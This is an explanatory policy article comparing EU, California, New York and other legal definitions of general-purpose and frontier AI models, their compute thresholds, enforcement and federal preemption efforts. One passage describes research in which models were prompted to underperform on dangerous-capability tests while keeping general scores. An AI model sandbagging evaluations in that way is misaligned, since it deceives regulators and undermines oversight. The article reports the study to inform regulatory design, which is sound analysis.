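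The best-known public dispute has been over a companion document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text on how providers can meet their duties. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, as reported in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses to sign is still covered by the definition. It must demonstrate compliance some other way, and the Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information.

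The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and it can amend or withdraw them. The July 2025 version still appeared to be current in early December 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

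The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the office expects companies to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but she didn't name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty.

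If that number is right, the requests went well beyond the few companies with the most powerful models. The requests don't show how the AI Office would treat a borderline case, and no decision on whether a particular model is general-purpose seems to be public yet.

The AI Office may not look for borderline cases soon, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It does have time, since it has five years to impose a fine, and the Commission's draft procedural rules would restart that limit with each of six kinds of investigative step, up to ten years in total (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

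Providers that released a model before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Commission applies this deadline throughout the model's life and treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model. A company could therefore keep improving a model from early 2025 and selling the new versions under the later deadline, while a competitor that trained a new model had to comply at once. It is unknown whether any company has delayed a new training run for this reason, and the advantage ends in August 2027.

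### Definitions in other countries

Few governments outside the EU have defined general-purpose AI models in binding law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the UK, but not the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models. Seventeen of the twenty (all but Peru, South Africa and Switzerland) have some definition of general-purpose AI or of a related class such as generative AI.

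Most of these definitions are in strategies and guidance. Only five binding instruments contain one: the EU's AI Act, two from South Korea, and one each from Australia and Brazil. The Australian standard binds suppliers of internet services, not model developers, and the Brazilian resolution governs the courts' own use of AI. Another 15 binding instruments impose duties relevant to general-purpose AI without defining it. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments define general-purpose AI most precisely in the documents where precision matters least.

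Just over two thirds of the 52 definitions in the study don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is the core of Article 3(63). Many refer only to what a model produces, such as text or images, so they would include a narrow image generator that the EU might exclude. The EU is the only jurisdiction in the study that separates models from systems in binding law. The comparison somewhat favours the EU, because the researchers derived their checklist partly from the AI Act.

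Only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold or let an authority designate particular models. In the other fifteen jurisdictions with a definition, developers must judge whether a written description fits their model, much as EU developers would if they had only the text of Article 3(63).

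## Frontier models in EU, California and New York law

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives a training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to place the model in the AI Act's most capable class, general-purpose models with systemic risk. It isn't a "frontier model" in California or New York, because both states set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

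### The EU's presumption

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

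Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers allocate compute for a large training run in advance, so the Commission expects them, under its guidelines, to estimate the amount before the run starts. The two-week period can therefore begin before there is a model to test.

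A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The strongest case might come from a developer that used a lot of compute on a design that didn't work and ended up well behind its competitors. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, including parameters, training data, benchmark results, number of users and reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A model that was cheap to train but is very widely used could therefore have the same duties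 as the largest ones. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment, but not until six months after the decision.

Those duties are heavier than the paperwork required for other general-purpose models. The provider must test the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

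The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in April that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. One reason to hesitate is that developers need to know the threshold before they plan a training run. Raising it to 10^26 would also immediately remove models like Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption, though the Commission could still designate them individually.

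### The two state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will apply from 1 January 2027. After amendments in March 2026, its main definitions match California's almost word for word.

SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Software trained only to design proteins would not meet that definition, however much compute its training used. This leaves a gap, because both laws are partly aimed at AI that could help people make biological weapons.

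Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report with each new model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a contact channel, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The California and New York laws both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

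Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. They have to summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment that concerns their internal use of the models.

The next table uses the amended RAISE text from the New York State Senate and Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

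| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Can a developer above it rebut? | Yes | No | No |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Stated link to the territory | Model on the EU market | None | Developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
| Time to report most critical incidents | Depends on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
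| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

California and New York also differ in who can adapt the rules. The office within New York's Department of Financial Services that will run the RAISE Act can issue regulations. It probably can't use them to change the 10^26 threshold, since the Act has it recommend changes to the statute in an annual report that starts in 2028.

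### What counts towards 10^26

Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the EU's training compute threshold, but 38% of the threshold in California and New York. Meta's revenue makes no difference, because the states' revenue threshold applies only to companies that have a frontier model. A model with the same number of parameters would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

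A model can also reach the threshold after its release. Both states count the computing used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers) or other material modification by the developer. The same model would reach the threshold if Meta gave it another 6.2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning.

The result is less clear when someone else does the later training. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the resulting model looks like a frontier model. But a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute, and neither company has. Read literally, the California and New York laws could therefore cover the model as a frontier model while nobody has duties for it. In the EU,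 the original model would have been above the threshold from the start.

Synthetic data may create another difference. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate private training data with another model. The Commission would normally add the two, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The state definitions don't mention data generation, so the developer could argue that its total is 8 × 10^25 and that it has no frontier model. This is only a possibility, and a state attorney general could answer that producing the data was part of training.

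The EU's wording counts only floating-point operations, which leaves a small gap. California and New York also count integer operations, so a developer couldn't avoid their thresholds by switching to integer arithmetic.

### A rich laboratory, a start-up and a university

Now suppose that three organisations each train the same general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Developer | EU | California | New York, from 2027 |
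|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $5 billion in revenue | Systemic risk duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties, registration and a share of the state's costs |
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue | Systemic risk duties | Lighter duties | Lighter duties |
| New York university doing academic research | Excluded if research is the model's sole purpose | Depends on the university's revenue | Exempt |

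The start-up's case shows the biggest difference between EU and state law. Its model is as capable as the rich laboratory's and could do the same damage, but California and New York don't require the start-up to have a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is a gap in laws meant to address that risk. The revenue threshold spares young companies some paperwork, but a start-up that can train at this scale has plenty of money, since 10^26 operations cost roughly $110 million at the chip prices assumed in the previous section.

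Even the start-up's lighter duties may be hard to enforce, because in both states the main civil penalties the attorney general can seek apply only to large frontier developers.

The revenue threshold also applies with a delay. A company whose revenue grew from $50 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would face the heavier duties only in 2028, by which time it might have released several more models.

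Counting affiliates' revenue blocks the most obvious way to stay below the revenue threshold, which is to put the laboratory in a subsidiary that earns nothing. Google DeepMind, for example, has to count its parent company's revenue. But an affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it or is under the same control, and neither law defines "control". A large company could finance a start-up through a minority stake and license its models, and the start-up would arguably count only its own revenue. Such investments are common in AI for ordinary commercial reasons, and there seems to be no documented case of one made to stay below the threshold.

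New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a research computing consortium. A university in Boston that used its model in New York would get no exemption. California has no academic exemption, and its revenue test counts money from any source. A big research university can take in billions of dollars from tuition, grants and hospitals, so it might be a large frontier developer without ever having sold any AI. No university is known to have trained a model on the scale these laws cover.

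### How the thresholds moved

California's threshold of 10^26 operations goes back to SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the cost threshold would have changed only with inflation.

The cost clause protected small developers, and the protection would have grown as chips got cheaper. If the price had fallen from $2 to $1.50 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $84 million, and the bill would no longer have covered the model.

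Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, summarises the objections as the bill being too broadly written and not properly based on risk. In his veto message, however, Newsom objected that the bill was too narrow as well as too broad. He warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

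In July 2025 Wiener reworked an existing bill, SB 53, to add transparency duties for frontier developers and stronger protection for whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom had earlier objected to regulating by size, but on 29 September 2025 he signed the final version, which still does so using the 10^26 threshold. The burden on companies changed most. SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a way to shut models down, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish and report information.

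Legislators in both states also changed the definitions while they were negotiating.

| Law | Earlier version | Law as it now stands |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Revenue line of $100 million | $500 million |
| SB 53 | Attorney general could update definitions | Department of Technology recommends updates each year |
| RAISE | Model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Model above 10^26 operations |
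| RAISE | Distilled versions of frontier models included above $5 million in compute | No separate clause |
| RAISE | Developer had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE | Fines up to $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Raising California's revenue threshold spared mid-sized companies the heavier duties. The law is also more predictable because only the legislature can now change the numbers in the definitions, whereas an attorney general could have expanded a law that the same office enforces. Updates will be slower, since the legislature may ignore the department's advice. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

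In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill that would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the compute to produce it cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the main threshold.

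This clause was narrower than it looks, because the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A small company that distilled someone else's model for $6 million would have had no duties under it. The clause would mostly have covered smaller models made by the big laboratories. An earlier draft on the New York State Senate's website had put the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer, so the drafters were evidently still deciding where it belonged.

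Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the compute-spending threshold with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

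The amendments weakened the law overall, but they extended it to some developers whose models had cost too little to be covered. Under the June version, a start-up that trained a model above 10^26 operations for $80 million and earned $20 million a year would have had no duties. Now it has to publish a transparency report and report incidents. A start-up that spent $150 million on the same kind of model would have had the full set of duties under the June version, but now has only the lighter ones.

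*The new frontier*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), calls New York's rapid alignment with California the "Sacramento Effect". The largest developers can also accept the shared approach. According to the RAISE Act's findings, major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring such frameworks, even though the federal government has turned against state regulation.

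Illinois has since joined California and New York with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026. The Act uses the same $500 million threshold, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of the duties start in 2028. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three states' laws look intentionally coordinated. Illinois is the only state that requires an independent audit of large developers' safety practices.

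### Which models and developers the laws reach

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most counts rely on outside estimates, especially those of the research group Epoch AI. Two spring 2026 reports on Epoch AI's data, both from the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, disagree on how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP. The first, in April, gave 12. A month later, *Epoch AI May 7 Data* gave more than 30 and described the number as having more than doubled.

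The April figure is probably wrong, because Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 such models by June 2025. "More than 30" is best treated as a minimum, and the number by December 2026 is likely to be much higher. This count also differs from the number of models that currently meet the EU's duties, because some may not be on the EU market and older ones have until August 2027 to comply.

Fewer models exceed 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that at least two models from 2025 do, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers that the Illinois law covers, and California and New York use the same $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Google and Meta have revenue far above the threshold,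 so whether they are covered depends only on their models' training compute.

New York will have a requirement similar to the EU's notification duty. Large frontier developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. California has no register, although a large developer that doesn't publish a framework will be fairly easy to notice.

### "Frontier AI" in UK policy

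The UK has no statute that defines frontier AI. The term comes from government papers and international declarations. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The summit's declaration also included narrow AI with comparably harmful capabilities, so the protein-design software that the American definitions leave out could count as frontier AI in the UK.

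This test compares a model's capabilities with those of other models, so the standard rises as they improve. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI in 2023 but no longer is, although its capabilities haven't declined. The AI Act also defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models, but it adds a numerical threshold so that providers know when to notify the Commission. Without such a threshold, a British developer would have to compare its model with rivals' models that it may not have seen.

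The vagueness has done little harm so far because hardly any law depends on the term. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, so nobody has to prove that a model qualifies. In July 2024 the government promised legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. A law with fines would need a more precise definition than the one in the summit papers.

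### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress has not overridden the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't override a state statute, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

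The trade group CCIA argues for a single national standard. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The objection that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the states have copied each other's definitions, but companies still face different reporting deadlines and, in Illinois, audits.

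In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expected the effect to be greatest on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but counted a company as even an ordinary frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million. The start-up with $20 million in revenue would have had no duties as a frontier developer, regardless of what its model could do.

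Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It also uses the 10^26 threshold, and as introduced it would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stay in force. Senate negotiators have been working on a separate draft. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that this draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government stop a model's release.

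Bills that haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them just as the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

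## Capable models below the compute line, and other ways to define the frontier

In December 2024, five months after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 3% of the threshold in California and New York. Training Llama 3.1 405B took more than 11 times as much compute.

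The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the two models with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 88.5% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1% | 51.1% | 65.0% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 90.2% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 24.5% | 50.8% |

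These scores look modest now, but DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best model available at the time. It matched or beat Llama on all four tests, yet the EU presumed that Llama had high-impact capabilities and did not presume the same of DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek-V3 was not an outlier. Bommasani and colleagues, advising California's governor, listed eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025. The developers of four published enough information to estimate the compute used in the main training run.

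| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S | 56 billion | 16 trillion | 5.4 × 10^24 |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |

All four are below 10^25. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that a fifth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below 10^26. So at least five of the eight models that the governor's advisers considered frontier models in March would not have met the definition of "frontier model" in the law the governor signed in September.

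### Why capability and compute come apart

Models usually improve at a fairly predictable rate when developers train them with more compute and keep the same method. This is the reason for using compute as a stand-in for capability, but the pattern holds only while the method stays the same.

As methods improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) found a faster trend in capability per parameter, which had doubled about every three and a half months among the best open models. This trend can't be converted directly into compute, because developers often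 improve a small model by training it on much more data.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Together, these improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency, whereas earlier work had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from improvements that help mainly in large training runs, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the headline rate, so legislators can't use one average to predict when a model trained with little compute will match one trained with far more.

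Any fixed compute threshold will probably go out of date sooner if AI is helping researchers find better methods. In November 2026, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed the speedup mostly to the use of AI in research. However, it measured capability, not capability per unit of compute.

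Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models from other companies on 800,000 examples, many of them produced by R1, its model trained to reason at length. One of the smaller models, which had 7 billion parameters and had taken less than 10^24 FLOP to train, solved 55.5% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chatbot model at the time, solved 9.3%. GPT-4o remained far better at most other things, but the small model had acquired one hard skill with too little compute to reach any threshold in force.

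R1 shows how much developers can gain from reinforcement learning after the main training run. DeepSeek built it from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, but R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the same competition, compared with 39.2% for V3. DeepSeek reports that the additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of what V3 had needed. The EU and the two states count this later training toward their compute thresholds, but it added very little to R1's total.

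None of the thresholds includes the compute a model uses when it answers. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation ran an early version of OpenAI's o3 on its test of visual puzzles at two compute settings. The model scored 75.7% at the lower setting and 87.5% at the higher one, which used about 172 times as much compute per puzzle. Its training was the same in both cases, so its legal status would be too. A regulator with a small testing budget might see less of what such a model can do than a customer with more to spend.

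A newer model can take less compute to train than the one it replaces. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that this was probably true of GPT-5, because OpenAI had concentrated on later training instead of a bigger initial run. Developers do not appear to have published compute figures for the leading models of late 2026. Several probably exceed 10^26, but outsiders can't check that, or whether the models trained with more compute are more capable.

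### The case for keeping the compute test

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter. It argues that a threshold should identify models that deserve a closer look, and that regulators should then use other evidence to decide which of them need strict rules. Compute suits this job because it is hard to disguise and can be measured before there is a model to test. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves bills and usage records that an auditor can check.

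If a compute threshold catches a harmless model, later testing can clear it. Missing a dangerous model is much harder to correct, because that model may not be tested later. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, although the Commission does not appear to have used that power yet. California and New York have no equivalent.

Another argument for compute thresholds rests on the same efficiency gains that seem to undermine them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that better methods help rich developers as well as poor ones. The companies that spend most should therefore reach new and possibly dangerous capabilities first. Rules covering those companies would give everyone else some warning before the same capabilities became cheap.

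This seems right, but the warning may be short. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. A high threshold looks appropriate if the danger is a capability that nobody has yet seen, but it will miss more of the risk every year if the danger is a known capability in careless hands.

Legislators could lower the threshold as methods improve, but each reduction would cover more ordinary models, and some bills make any change difficult. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

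### Has anyone stayed under a line on purpose?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry California's thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". A company might stop training just short of 10^26 operations, or arrange its business to keep revenue under $500 million. Brookings gives no example of either, and there seem to be no documented cases.

DeepSeek-V3's low training compute doesn't show that DeepSeek was trying to avoid regulation. The company had obvious reasons to economise, since compute is expensive and US export controls kept the best chips out of China. It could also have used almost three times as much compute and stayed under the EU's threshold. A low figure for GPT-5 wouldn't show an intent to avoid regulation either, because every developer wants to train models more efficiently anyway.

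Better evidence that developers deliberately keep models below a threshold would be an internal document, or a cluster of models just below the threshold with few just above it. Epoch AI had counted 30 or more models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, which is evidence against this, though the EU's duties had not yet begun to apply.

The incentive to stay below the thresholds is also weaker than the word "cliff" suggests, at least for the biggest companies. A large developer that already has one frontier model under California law needs a safety framework whether or not its next model crosses the compute line. Keeping that model below 10^26 operations would mainly spare the developer a transparency report, and might give up a lead over its competitors. A start-up approaching $500 million in revenue has more to gain by waiting, because the heavier duties would all begin to apply at once. But few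 start-ups would turn away customers to avoid publishing a framework.

Companies do design around a threshold when crossing it would shut them out of a market. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded certain limits, one of which was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the rate cut from 600 to 400, and said publicly that it met the government's test. Nvidia then made a similar version of its next chip, the H800, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The US government changed the test in October 2023 to cover both chips. A ban on selling is a much stronger incentive than a duty to publish documents, so this doesn't show that AI developers will treat the 10^26 threshold the same way. It does suggest that they would design around a law that banned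 training above a set amount of compute.

### Testing capabilities, or regulating companies

Legislators who distrust compute thresholds can instead test what models do, regulate large developers as organisations, name specific companies, or list dangerous traits. The next table applies each option to four cases, the last three of which are invented.

| Case | Compute line | Capability test | Large developers | Named firms | Listed traits |
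|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 | Misses | Probably catches | Depends on the spending line | Misses | Probably catches |
| Start-up's failed model, 2 × 10^26 operations | Catches | Misses | Probably misses | Misses | Probably misses |
| Small distilled model from a leading laboratory | Misses | Catches if dangerous skills survive | Catches | Catches | Catches if a trait survives |
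| Small firm's protein software that could help design a weapon | Misses | Catches if the test covers biology | Misses | Misses | Probably catches |

A capability test is the best option in principle because it measures something close to the risk, but somebody has to choose the tests, and a developer could make its model fail them. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on general ones. An examiner who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models lacked the dangerous knowledge. Compute records would be harder to fake, which is a good reason to combine compute thresholds with capability tests. Compute would determine which developers must have their models tested, and regulators could designate models that fall below the compute line.

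Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply the rules to companies instead of models. The trigger might be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the danger depends on a company's overall conduct, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release. Under such a rule, nobody would have to decide whether a merged or fine-tuned model is new, or which operations count towards its compute total. A company that moved from large training runs to reinforcement learning and distillation would keep the same duties.

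An entity rule could miss newcomers. DeepSeek estimated that the final training of V3 cost $5.6 million, excluding staff, earlier research and the purchase of the chips. Its total spending was certainly much higher, but a spending threshold high enough to exempt most start-ups could have exempted DeepSeek too. An entity rule would also need a definition of corporate control, which the state laws lack.

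The California and New York laws combine the two approaches, as did the draft Great American AI Act. A purely entity-based law would not use a compute threshold.

### The White House accord

The simplest way to regulate companies is to name them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The firms are Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). The accord's standards include independent audits and protection against systems gaining unauthorised access (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

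A list like this makes clear who is on it, and a signatory can't get off it by training a smaller model. But it omits Microsoft and Amazon, which both train their own models, as well as every Chinese developer and any start-up that might overtake one of the six next year. Lists also go out of date when companies merge or reorganise. When Reuters reported on the accord's first deadlines in December 2026, it named the sixth company as SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI.

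These omissions matter less while the accord is voluntary, because companies that haven't made a commitment can't violate it. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Open Magazine reports that Washington is considering giving the agreement legal force. A binding version would need a rule for adding and removing companies, and that rule would have to be the kind of definition the list lacks.

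### Testing the superintelligence ban on a chatbot

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, uses a list of traits. Three parts of the Act are relevant here, and each has its own scope.

The first part of the Sanders proposal is a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second part is a temporary pause on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new federal department has staff and rules. The third is a ban on any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic".

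Critics object mainly to the third part. Reason explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of them, which Reason argues would outlaw AI already in use.

The table applies five of the traits to an ordinary general-purpose chatbot that drafts emails, explains homework and writes computer code. Reason describes two of these traits, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the other three.

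| Trait | Does the chatbot have it? |
|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development | Probably, if writing and running code for AI experiments is enough |
| Can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers | Likely for the strongest models, doubtful for small ones |
| Can "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Depends how much help counts, and whether a refusal matters |
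| Can deceive humans | Yes, read literally |
| Can modify its own functions | Doubtful, unless it can edit the software it runs on |

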